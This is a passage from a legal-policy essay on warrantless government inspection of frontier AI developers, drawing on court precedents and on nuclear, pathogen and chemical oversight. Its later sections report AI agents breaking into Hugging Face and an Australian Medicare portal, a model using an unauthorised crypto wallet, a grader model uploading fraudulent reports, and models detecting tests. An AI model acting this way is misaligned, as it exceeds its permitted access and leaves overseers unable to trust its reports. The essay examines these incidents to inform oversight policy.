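The bill would still not create government inspections, because it would not let Commerce Department staff enter laboratories. It would license verifiers but only register developers. If Congress passed it, though, the government would have a far stronger argument than it has now that frontier AI is closely regulated. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the biggest companies would know that a licensed outsider would assess them at least twice a year.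 Later inspection rules could build on these requirements.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over audits and verification by anyone other than the developer, including any duty to give access to a model, its weights or its training data for that purpose. This would almost certainly cover a state inspector examining a model for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill aims to displace. A December 2025 executive order also told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that they considered too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects California's and New York's to be prime targets. Because these state rules may not survive the next few years, they are weak evidence of settled, pervasive regulation.

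Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it has not been enacted. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the act would ban superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban is an awkward basis for warrantless inspections, as Justice Rehnquist's example of illegal drugs in *Dewey* showed. The exception depends on the owner having entered a lawful trade knowing its rules. A company suspected of building a banned system looks more like a criminal suspect, whose premises the police can search with a warrant.

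Export controls already give federal officials some authority over technology companies. The Commerce Department can inform a company by letter that it needs a licence to send a particular item abroad, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department inspect the records of anyone the controls cover. A developer that received such a letter would have a licensing duty, but that duty would cover exports, not how the company trains or tests models at home. The act also covers makers of machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts. Like the wage rules in *Barlow's*, export rules do not give a company notice of inspections on other subjects, such as AI safety.

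### Access by invitation

Some outsiders already work inside the leading AI laboratories with the companies' permission. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

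OpenAI described its own arrangement the next month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within a scope they agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of this raises a Fourth Amendment question. The evaluators are private, no statute compelled the companies to admit them, and a company that agrees to an examination cannot challenge it as an unlawful search. Consent would be enough even if the evaluators were federal officials, provided that the company gave it freely. An AI developer that admitted government inspectors after an official wrongly told it that the law required this could cite the appeals court's ruling in *Biswell* to argue that it had not freely consented.

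METR's daily work resembles that of bank examiners, and its staff may well learn more than a visiting inspector would. But examiners have statutory authority to enter banks, and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company it studies.

A company's consent also covers only the access it agreed to. Anthropic's invitation to METR does not extend to the Commerce Department, just as the business in *Barlow's* did not consent to government inspectors by letting its employees in. A regulator could read what METR publishes and ask its staff what they saw, subject to any confidentiality terms they had signed, but it could not rely on their presence to enter the building itself. If a future law made this kind of access a condition of doing business, the companies' agreement would no longer be voluntary in the same way, and a court would have to decide whether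 the government could lawfully demand it.

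## Could a new licensing law make it closely regulated?

Suppose Congress required a federal licence to train a frontier model, and made warrantless surprise inspections a condition of holding one. Some proposals come close to such a licence. Under the system proposed in *Certified Safe*, a company would need a regulator's permission before any training run above a large computing threshold. The regulator would monitor the run and keep the finished model off the market until it had passed an agreed set of safety experiments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a slower route to a similar system, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. Either system would regulate developers far more heavily than any current law does, but it would be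 new, and the companies would have operated for years without it.

### What the remark about nuclear power is worth

The government's best answer to the objection about newness comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A quarry company had argued that its regulation was too recent. Justice Marshall replied that if age were the only test, Congress could never authorise warrantless searches of "new or emerging industries", such as nuclear power with its "enormous potential safety and health problems". The Court repeated the passage six years later in a footnote to *Burger*.

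The remark gives the government only limited support. Lower courts must follow a decision's holding, meaning the reasoning the Supreme Court needed to reach its result, but they may depart from its side remarks. Marshall had to say that age alone does not settle the matter, because the trial court had ruled for the quarry on age alone. He did not have to decide anything about nuclear power, which he mentioned only to show where the quarry's argument led. He also did not say that danger was enough. His example assumed "the most carefully structured inspection program", and he had just written that the duration of a regulatory scheme will often be important.

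The *Burger* majority quoted the remark but did not base its decision on it. Justice Blackmun tied car dismantling to the older junk trade rather than saying that a new industry needs no history of regulation. A court could read that as a sign that a history of regulation still matters when the government can show one.

Justice Brennan's dissent in *Burger* is more helpful to a regulator than its result suggests. He wrote that the Court had at first exempted two kinds of industry from the warrant rule, those with a long tradition of regulation and those involving an "inherent and immediate danger to health or life", a phrase he took from a 1972 law journal note. On that account, danger alone could qualify an industry for the exception. But Brennan added that *Dewey* had made the pervasiveness of regulation decisive, so he did not think danger could replace it.

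A developer cannot defeat the exception merely by showing that AI regulation is recent, but the government would still have to show a real hazard and a dense set of rules.

### The hazard and the government's interest

The first *Burger* criterion, a substantial government interest behind the regulatory scheme, should be easy to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted protecting the liquor tax from fraud as such an interest, and preventing mass casualties is plainly more important. The evidence of hazard would matter more in deciding whether the industry is closely regulated at all, since *Patel* made risk to the public part of that decision.

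That evidence has become much stronger in the past year. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

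A developer's lawyers would point out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. These are fair points about what the public could do with the released product, but they are weaker objections to inspecting the developer, which holds the weights and can run a model with its safeguards off. One purpose of an inspection would be to check that the safeguards are in place.

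A harder objection is that the Court in *Dewey* relied on mining's "notorious history of serious accidents", and AI has no such history. Marshall's nuclear example suggests that such a history is not essential, since he wrote of "potential" problems. In *Dewey*, Congress had made detailed findings about the dangers of mining but none about stone quarries in particular, and the Court said in a footnote that putting quarries in the act was "presumptively equivalent to a finding" that quarrying is inherently dangerous. The government could argue that a licensing law limited to frontier developers deserves the same presumption, though relying on that would be unwise when Congress could hold hearings.

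Developers would also use the reasoning that kept hotels out of the exception, and argue that a model is harmless until a criminal misuses it. That argument is hard to maintain after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

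Some of the risk also arises inside the company before any customer is involved, whereas hotels created no comparable risk themselves. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the examples of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, and one that fails to vet new staff who then sabotage its safety systems. They also expect any dangerous tendencies in a model to appear during training.

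*Burger* also requires that the substantial interest "informs the regulatory scheme", so Congress could not justify a licence by the threat of cyberattacks and then fill it with conditions about copyright or political bias. If inspectors came to check those conditions, the developer would have a good argument that the threat of cyberattacks did not justify the search.

### A handful of companies and a licence

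In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* the Supreme Court said that the closely regulated industry "is the exception" and that the Labor Department "would make it the rule". A frontier licence would cover few companies, so its size would not raise that concern. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Belfield thinks governance can concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide, because the chips are so expensive and so few firms make them. He notes that each item controlled under the main nuclear export agreement has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

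A licence would also let the government use the argument that succeeded in *Biswell*, that a business which chooses to enter a regulated trade accepts its inspections. That argument fits existing developers poorly. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Dewey*, quoted a Ninth Circuit decision about another quarry, in which the court said it would be more accurate to say that the regulations had "entered" the operator's business than that he had entered a regulated one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be in the same position if a licensing law passed, because they are already in business.

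A separate authorisation for each new model would fix much of this. Companies make a new and very expensive decision each time they train a frontier model, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that they did so only once or twice a year. A company that began a run after the law took effect would know the terms. The argument would be weaker for models trained before then, which inspectors would presumably also want to see.

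Even then, the licence would be evidence of what the company expected and would not by itself waive its rights. The Tenth Circuit allowed a Kansas kennel owner's Fourth Amendment claim to proceed even though the state treats accepting a kennel licence as consent to inspection. A frontier developer could also argue that it had no real choice because its only alternative was to leave the business, though that matters less under the awareness test in *Dewey*.

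The argument from choice applies to the company, which chooses to train a model under a licence. If a court ever held that a model had Fourth Amendment rights of its own, the argument would probably not apply to the model, because the model does not choose to be trained.

### Can one law create the status it relies on?

The most serious legal difficulty is circularity. Frontier developers are not closely regulated now, so the same law would have to regulate them closely and authorize the warrantless inspections. Stewart raised this problem in *Dewey*, complaining that the majority never explained how quarry operators could have known about warrantless inspections until Congress told them. He also objected that on this logic the Fourth Amendment protects people less as the government regulates them more, when he would have expected the reverse. Brennan made a narrower objection in *Burger*,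 calling it "obvious bootstrapping" to count the inspections themselves as proof of pervasive regulation.

The Supreme Court has never fully resolved whether a statute that authorizes warrantless inspections can also supply the regulation that makes an industry closely regulated. In *Dewey*, the same statute did supply both, because the Court treated the mine act's inspection timetable as one of the things that gave owners notice. But the Court did not separate whether an industry is closely regulated from whether the inspection rules are an adequate substitute for a warrant until *Burger*, and in *Patel* it praised Los Angeles for not arguing that its inspection ordinance made hotels closely regulated. It is safest to assume that a court will do what the Tenth Circuit did with the kennel law, and set the inspection clause aside before deciding whether the remaining rules make the industry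 closely regulated.

Apart from the inspections themselves, a law that only made developers register, pay a fee and admit inspectors would regulate them very little. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would regulate them much more heavily. To get permission to train a model, a company would have to give the regulator details of it, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities would grow during training, and proof that agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator would then set specific conditions for release, and the company would have to run an experiment to satisfy each one. After release, the company would have continuing safety and security duties. A company subject to those rules would expect officials to check on it even if the statute didn't mention inspections.

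Congress could also address Brennan's complaint about the thin junkyard rules by setting standards for how developers store weights, who may access them and what testing is required before release. Current state laws leave these choices to each developer.

The industry's short history of regulation would remain a problem. The Supreme Court has not yet upheld warrantless inspections under the first law to regulate an industry. Dealers who shipped guns across state lines had needed federal licences since 1938, quarries had been under federal safety law for 12 years when Dewey turned the inspector away, and the junkyard law followed older rules for junk shops. Only the state transparency laws would precede a first federal AI licence, if those laws survived. *Dewey* implies that a short history should not rule out the exception for a dangerous new industry, but no majority has had to apply that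 point.

Congress could reduce the risk by phasing the law in. The licence and the safety standards could start at once, with inspectors getting warrants when a company refused them entry. The warrantless power could begin some years later, once every developer had worked under the standards. Belfield's gradual route would have a similar effect. Legislators who think the danger is urgent may not accept the delay, though *ex parte* warrants would still allow surprise visits in the meantime.

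### Telling frontier AI from ordinary software

Developers could also argue that, like every software company, they write code, rent servers and analyse data, mostly in ordinary offices. If that work can be closely regulated, cloud storage and online banking probably could be too, which is the result the *Patel* majority wanted to avoid.

The answer depends on how the law defines whom it covers. Current laws rely heavily on the computing power used in training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think works badly. The common threshold of 10²⁶ operations would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Counting operations is also difficult, because it is unclear whether to include those used to generate training data with another model or those from a failed run that was restarted. As computing gets cheaper, a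 fixed threshold also covers more companies that are far from the frontier.

They would rather regulate the company than the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Their main precedent is the regulation of banks and insurers, since American regulators have long set different rules for financial companies according to size. They would borrow banking law's tests of common control to stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its budget among subsidiaries.

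Ball and Ramakrishnan make a policy argument and do not discuss warrants, but a spending threshold would help a government in a Fourth Amendment case because the test in *Dewey* depends on what an owner must be aware of. A company knows whether it has spent a billion dollars, but it may not know whether it has crossed a computing threshold, because engineers count computation in different ways. The spending threshold also excludes nearly every software company in the country, which addresses most of the concern about covering ordinary work.

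A spending threshold only partly solves the problem, because a budget is a poor measure of danger. Congress regulated mines because mining kills people, whatever the size of the company. A covered developer could argue that the law singled out rich companies rather than a distinct industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss smaller companies if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, and they have no good answer for that case. They also criticize computing thresholds, noting that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

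An inspection law would probably do better to use one of the combinations they mention, covering a company only if it both spends above a set amount and has trained a model above a computing threshold. California's definition of a large developer already has this form, with revenue in place of spending. A combined definition describes what a company does as well as its size, so a court is more likely to recognise the companies it covers as a distinct trade.

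A company-wide definition also risks making inspections too broad. Google trains frontier models, but it also runs an email service, an advertising business and a search engine. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look at all of a developer's risky activities, including how it vets staff and protects its secrets. That makes sense for written rules, but an inspection clause that took the same approach could let officials into parts of Google unrelated to frontier AI. A court might then compare the clause with the workplace law in *Barlow's*, which let inspectors go anywhere that people worked. The mine act survived partly because Congress had tailored it to mining hazards.

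### Nuclear plants

Congress has already subjected other dangerous work to inspection, and AI proposals cite nuclear power most often. Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear-style regulation, with a licence for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff, at the strict end of the possible rules for AI, but they do not endorse it.

In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began permanently stationing resident inspectors at nuclear sites. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives these inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of the plant's regular employees, once they show identification and meet the security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

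The industry objected when the NRC proposed the access rule. Florida Power & Light said that it violated the Fourth Amendment, and General Atomics compared the free office that plants had to provide with the quartering of troops. Davis, who ran the NRC's inspection office, defended the agency's rule in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (1979), the paper that put the final version to the commissioners. He argued that all licensees had consented in advance to lawful inspections and that the exception for pervasively regulated businesses applied anyway. He also rejected a request to keep inspectors away from commercial secrets, because the law already obliged federal employees to protect them.

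Two years later, seven weeks after the *Dewey* decision, a federal trial court agreed with the agency's view. Radiation Technology, a New Jersey company licensed to use nuclear materials, had refused to pay $4,050 in penalties for violations that NRC inspectors had found. The court held that the inspectors had needed no warrant because the commercial use of nuclear materials is a pervasively regulated industry, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Radiation Technology, Inc* (1982). It also held that the company was entitled to a full trial before it had to pay. The government's own lawyer had promised Congress in 1969 that alleged violators would get one, according to the District of New Jersey's opinion, *US Nuclear Reg. Com'n v. Radiation Tech., Inc* (1981).

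The other main ruling, the Eighth Circuit's *Rushton v. Nebraska Public Power District* (1988), concerned two engineers who lost their jobs for refusing urine tests for drugs. They worked mostly in an office and spent six or seven hours a month at the nuclear plant. The court held that working there had already greatly reduced their expectation of privacy, because the industry was heavily regulated, guards controlled access and could search people at random, and NRC inspectors were permanently on site. That reasoning supports treating nuclear power as closely regulated, but the case did not involve inspectors entering a company's premises. The Supreme Court has not decided whether nuclear power is closely regulated.

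The argument from choice fits nuclear power better than frontier AI, because every private nuclear operator entered an industry that the government already controlled. Until 1954 federal law kept atomic energy almost entirely in government hands. The Atomic Energy Act of that year first allowed private companies to build reactors, and it also contained the inspection power that the NRC later used for its access rule. Frontier AI began in private companies, so a licensing law would come after those companies had already entered the industry.

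### Pathogen laboratories

The rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are a closer match, because Congress imposed them on work that was already under way. A 2002 law requires anyone who possesses a listed germ or toxin, such as anthrax, to register with the government. The statute provides only that the health and agriculture departments may inspect registered holders to ensure compliance. The regulations add that inspectors may come "without prior notification" and copy any relevant records.

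The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections* (2019), a set of training slides from the office that runs the system, describes a broad power of inspection. Inspectors may enter a registered laboratory "at any time without any preconditions". They will not sign a confidentiality agreement or a release from liability, and the laboratory may not copy their identity cards. They must, however, hold whatever security clearance the site requires and follow the programme's own policy on protecting sensitive information.

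The programme can enforce inspections without forcing entry. A laboratory that turns inspectors away breaks a condition of its registration and can lose that registration, and anyone who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without registration faces up to five years in prison. A frontier AI law could copy this by making it a crime to hold the weights of a covered model without a licence. The programme may also inspect a laboratory before it first registers, according to its *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*. Inspection at that stage is easier to defend, since an applicant who refuses does not get the certificate.

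The Supreme Court has not ruled on inspections of pathogen laboratories, and these laboratories were not among the four industries it counted as closely regulated in *Patel*. The inspections would be easier to defend than AI inspections because the government can list the pathogens by name, so a laboratory knows exactly what makes it subject to inspection, and because no one disputes that anthrax is dangerous. Their weakness is that inspectors can come at any time, with no required schedule, which makes the program look more like the junkyard law than the mine act.

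### Chemical plants

Congress requires warrants for chemical weapons inspections when the owner refuses consent. The United States belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty under which international inspectors visit factories that make or use certain chemicals. Belfield mentions these inspections as a model for overseeing AI. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 governs them and requires the government to ask the owner for consent first. If the owner refuses a routine visit, the government must get an administrative warrant. If the owner refuses an inspection that another country requested because it suspects a breach, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

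The Senate had insisted on both kinds of warrant in 1997 as a condition of approving the treaty. This was cautious, since the targets included plants that handled some of the most dangerous substances in commerce and were already subject to many federal rules. The warrant requirement also left courts with little to decide. The Supreme Court interpreted the 1998 act in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but that case concerned a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door and letterbox, and the Court did not rule on inspections.

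The act does not show that warrantless inspections of chemical plants would have been unlawful, because a legislature may give businesses more protection than the Constitution requires. The act would still be useful to an AI developer in court. If Congress thought inspectors could look for nerve agents with a warrant, the government would have to explain why they could not examine model weights and training logs with one too.

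## Do inspections need to be a surprise?

Even if a licensing law made frontier AI a closely regulated industry, a court could still strike down its inspection clause, because the second *Burger* criterion requires warrantless inspections to be necessary to the regulatory scheme. Governments usually argue that they are necessary because inspectors must arrive unannounced. That is true for some of what an AI inspector would check, but a judge can approve a surprise visit without telling the company, so the government also has to explain why seeking a warrant first would defeat the inspection.

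### Stolen parts and hotel registers

The Supreme Court accepted the argument that warrantless inspections are needed because evidence may disappear for stolen car parts in *Burger*, but rejected it for hotel registers in *Patel*. Stolen parts leave a junkyard whether or not the owner expects the police, so officers have to come often, and getting a warrant for each visit soon becomes a burden. A register is at risk only if the operator learns that someone wants to read it. A surprise visit is enough to protect it, and police can make one with a warrant.

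Most of what an AI developer might hide is more like the register, but some of it is more like the stolen parts. A company may delete old logs on a fixed schedule, and a short training run can start and finish between two visits. Frequent inspections would catch more of this, and getting warrants for them would be a small burden. Inspecting ten developers every month would take 120 warrants a year. The New York police unit that searched Burger's yard would have needed that many within a month.

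### Two ways to keep the surprise

In *Patel* the U.S. Supreme Court described two procedures that stop a business from tampering with evidence without taking away its protection.

One way to keep an inspection a surprise is an *ex parte* warrant, which a judge issues without notifying the company. The Court took this idea from *Barlow's*, where it imagined an inspector who is refused entry and returns later with a warrant. That sequence works badly for an AI developer, because its engineers could delete records in the hours between visits. The agency would need to get the warrant before the first visit. *Patel* allows this, and it adds little work when the agency plans its inspections in advance. If officials learn that a company is destroying evidence at that moment, they can rely on the separate exception for emergencies.

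The other procedure is to guard the evidence until a hearing on the owner's objection. The Court compared this to cases in which police held a suspect's phone, or kept a man out of his home, while they applied for a warrant.

Guarding works well for one book behind a reception desk, but a developer's logs may sit on thousands of machines in several states, and an engineer at home can delete them while an officer stands next to the server. To protect them, officials would have to lock staff out of their accounts or disconnect the machines, which could shut down a service that millions of people use. It would be less disruptive to have the developer or its cloud provider copy the disputed records as soon as the inspector asks for them, and keep the copy sealed until a neutral official has ruled. A statute would have to require this, and it would not help if the company had already deleted the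 records.

So the government could fairly argue that one of the Court's two alternatives does not suit digital evidence. But the other, the *ex parte* warrant, does, and a court that follows *Patel* closely would probably consider that enough to defeat the claim of necessity. The Ninth Circuit, which did not consider *ex parte* warrants in the massage case, might be more lenient toward the government than the Tenth, which wanted evidence from practice in the kennel case.

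### What a developer could hide, and how fast

The need for surprise varies a great deal depending on what an inspector wants to see. The estimates in this table assume a developer that is willing to cheat.

| What the inspector checks | Time needed to hide or change it | Value of surprise | Case for skipping the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety settings and monitoring software | Seconds to minutes | High | Strongest, mainly for inspectors stationed on site |
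| Models in use inside the company | Minutes | High | Moderate |
| Logs | Minutes, though backups may survive | High, unless someone else holds a copy | Weak if the law requires preservation |
| Safety test results | Minutes, but staff remember them | Some | Weak |
| Large training runs | Minutes to pause, but billing and power records remain | Some | Weak |
| Copies of model weights | Minutes to hours | Low | Weak |
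| Chips | Hours for one server, weeks for a large cluster | Low | Weak |
| A data centre | Months or years | None | Very weak |

**Safety settings** offer the best argument for surprise inspections. They include the filters that block dangerous requests, the software that monitors what AI agents do, and the controls on who can copy the weights. An inspector needs to see them as they are on an ordinary day, and a company could fix them while the inspector waits at reception.

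The best argument against requiring a warrant applies only when an agency stations inspectors permanently at a developer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats those resident inspectors as a precedent for full-time auditors at AI companies. A warrant for a single search would not cover years of daily access, and it would make little sense to ask a judge's permission each time a resident inspector looked at a screen. This argument does not apply to a law that sends inspectors twice a year.

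The government would also have a reasonable case for surprise inspections of models used inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main challenges for its proposed approval system. A developer could let its engineers use a model that the regulator had not approved, then cut off access when inspectors arrived. The logs would still show the use unless someone deleted them.

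A developer that rents its chips would find it hard to hide a large training run, even with a day's warning of an inspection. Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume after a fault, so the company could stop an illegal run, show the inspectors idle chips, and restart it the next morning. But the cloud provider would still have records of the chips' use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that providers already collect data on the type of chips, the hours used and the power drawn, largely for billing. A developer cannot easily alter another company's records. If the developer owns its data centres, no cloud provider holds such records, though the electricity supply may still reveal a large run. Ansari warns that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and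 found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

A surprise inspection is little better than an announced one at finding extra **copies of the weights**. A model's weights are files, and staff could copy them to a machine in another city long before any inspection. An inspector can check who has access to the official copies, but searching an office can't prove that there isn't another copy elsewhere. Because a search is unlikely to find extra copies, the government would struggle to show that it needs to search for them without a warrant.

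The same problem affects small numbers of chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced around half of the innovations used in two well-known models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight such chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large clusters in data centres are closest to the building-code violations in *See*, because nobody could empty a hall of servers in the few minutes before an inspection.

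**Test results** are somewhere in between. Someone could delete a file showing that a model helped with a biological weapon, but the people who ran the test would remember it. A laboratory that wanted to hide a bad result would also probably do so long before an inspection. Interviews and whistleblower protections are likely to reveal more than an unannounced visit.

### How much surprise inspections find elsewhere

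Research on other industries gives some support to surprise inspections, but less than regulators often assume. The clearest figures in their favour come from *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022), which examined 5,550 inspections of 757 meat, fish and dairy plants in Finland between 2016 and 2019. It compared announced and unannounced visits using only planned inspections of plants that had done well the time before. Inspectors found faults that could endanger or mislead consumers in about 16% of the 828 unannounced inspections and 7% of the 2,929 announced ones.

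The gap was widest for things staff can fix quickly. Serious faults in storage hygiene were about nine times as common on unannounced visits, and faults in workers' protective clothing were about eight times as common. The ratio was about three for building upkeep and smallest, at just over two, for the plants' own sampling and testing, which is the category closest to an AI developer's safety tests.

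The study was observational, and the researchers could not test the difference between announced and unannounced visits for statistical significance. Inspectors may also have chosen to surprise the plants they trusted least, which would exaggerate the effect. Kosola and colleagues also describe an earlier study of food businesses in which a day's notice changed the grades but an hour's notice gave managers too little time to correct faults. At an AI developer, however, an hour would be plenty of time for an engineer to change a software setting.

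A randomised trial in Danish hospitals, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), found no benefit from surprise visits. It assigned 12 hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones, and surveyors checked all of them against the national accreditation standards. Over 16,202 measurements, the two groups' rates of non-compliance differed by 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (P = 0.54). The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Finnish comparison, although the trial covered only 23 hospitals.

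The results are easier to reconcile if surprise matters more for daily conduct than for how an organisation is set up. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben reached a similar view in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (2013), which reviewed earlier research and studied nursing homes. Unannounced visits gave inspectors a better picture of the care residents received, though they did not reveal more risks or different ones. Announced visits were better for judging the organisation. If AI is similar, a regulator could review a developer's safety framework and staffing by appointment, and make surprise visits only to check live settings and running models.

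*Short Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods Literature review*, which covers the accreditation of health services, found too little research to say whether surprise or short-notice inspections work better than those with ordinary notice. The body that accredits American hospitals switched to unannounced visits in 2006 because it thought this was the "right thing to do", according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a 2026 study protocol. Australia now requires short-notice assessments, for which hospitals might get 48 hours' warning.

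The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also come to favour surprise inspections. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, had pointed out that the FDA generally announced inspections of foreign drug factories in advance, unlike domestic ones, and the FDA planned a pilot to measure the difference this made. In May 2025 the agency said it would build on the pilot, held in India and China, and make more unannounced visits abroad. A court can't learn from that policy decision how much surprise adds to an inspection.

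None of this research measures the benefits or drawbacks of requiring a warrant. A government could use the Finnish figures to show that inspections should be unannounced, but the figures would be the same if every inspector had carried an *ex parte* warrant.

### Cheating that a surprise visit would miss

The Volkswagen diesel scandal shows how notice can destroy evidence and why surprise does not always solve the problem. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

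A surprise laboratory test would not have caught this, because the software responded to the pattern of the test, whether or not the test was announced. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They did not need a power of entry because anyone could buy the cars.

AI inspectors face a similar problem, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Scher writes that the field lacks evaluation methods that stay reliable as models become more test-aware. Arriving unannounced would not solve this if the model recognised the inspectors' test. Logs of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would be more informative, which makes preserving them more important.

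Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included obstructing justice, because employees had deleted documents after learning that the company was about to order staff to preserve them. A government lawyer could cite this to show that people at a large, well-known company will destroy records when warned in advance. A developer's lawyer could reply that an *ex parte* warrant would have given them no warning either.

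### What OpenAI found out late

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are the best evidence so far of how long an AI developer can go without noticing or reporting a problem. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On June 26, for example, a model made a payment with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. OpenAI also did not learn of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

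The Australian case has the most detailed timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

- **June 19:** An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public.
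- **August 12:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally. It found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first noticed the email the next day.

The agency took several more days to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office only learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

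The delay had two parts. For almost eight weeks OpenAI had the evidence but had not found it. Surprise would not have helped an inspector who arrived in July, because they would still have had to pick out one run among billions. For about the next four weeks the company knew about the breach, but Australia did not yet know. An inspector who asked for the internal list of incidents in late August would probably have learned about it, but so would an official who subpoenaed the list, unless the company had removed the entry. A legal deadline for reporting would have dealt with those four weeks more directly than an inspection or a subpoena.

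These cases strengthen the argument for outside oversight because they show that a developer's own monitoring can miss serious misconduct. They give less support to the argument that inspectors can't wait for a warrant, since the records survived for months and OpenAI used them to find the breaches. But OpenAI chose to publish these cases. A law also has to cover developers that would rather delete their records, and voluntary disclosures can't show how often developers delete them.

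Agents have also interfered with checks on their own behaviour, and the disclosure framework OpenAI announced in September covers models that evaded oversight, according to ABC News. In the most recent case Forlini describes, on October 6, a model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Inspectors may therefore find records that a model falsified without the company's knowledge. An unannounced visit would not prevent this, but keeping the records where the models cannot alter them would help.

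### Records that nobody can quietly change

Inspectors would have much less need for surprise if a developer could not alter its records without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a short code from each new entry and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry changes every code that follows. If the developer sends the latest code to the regulator each day, an inspector who arrives months later can recalculate the codes and see whether anyone has altered the entries. The code does not reveal what the entries say, so the regulator does not have to hold the developer's secrets.

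Scher similarly suggests keeping a cryptographically signed ledger for companies' software code that can be audited later. The proposal is part of a plan to verify an international halt to some AI research, but a domestic regulator could use it too. Ansari likewise argues that AI hardware needs to reveal tampering but doesn't have to make it impossible, which is the standard international nuclear inspectors apply. The hardware is less ready than the software. Many AI chips already count their own operations, but the counters were built for debugging and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into wide use.

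Congress could also require developers to preserve logs, test results and records of changes to safety settings for a fixed number of years. *Patel* does not bar such a requirement. The requirement would stop companies from deleting old logs on their own schedules, and those logs are the AI evidence most like the stolen parts in *Burger*. Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency is already a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, and a clear duty to preserve records would make it easier to prove that a deletion was deliberate.

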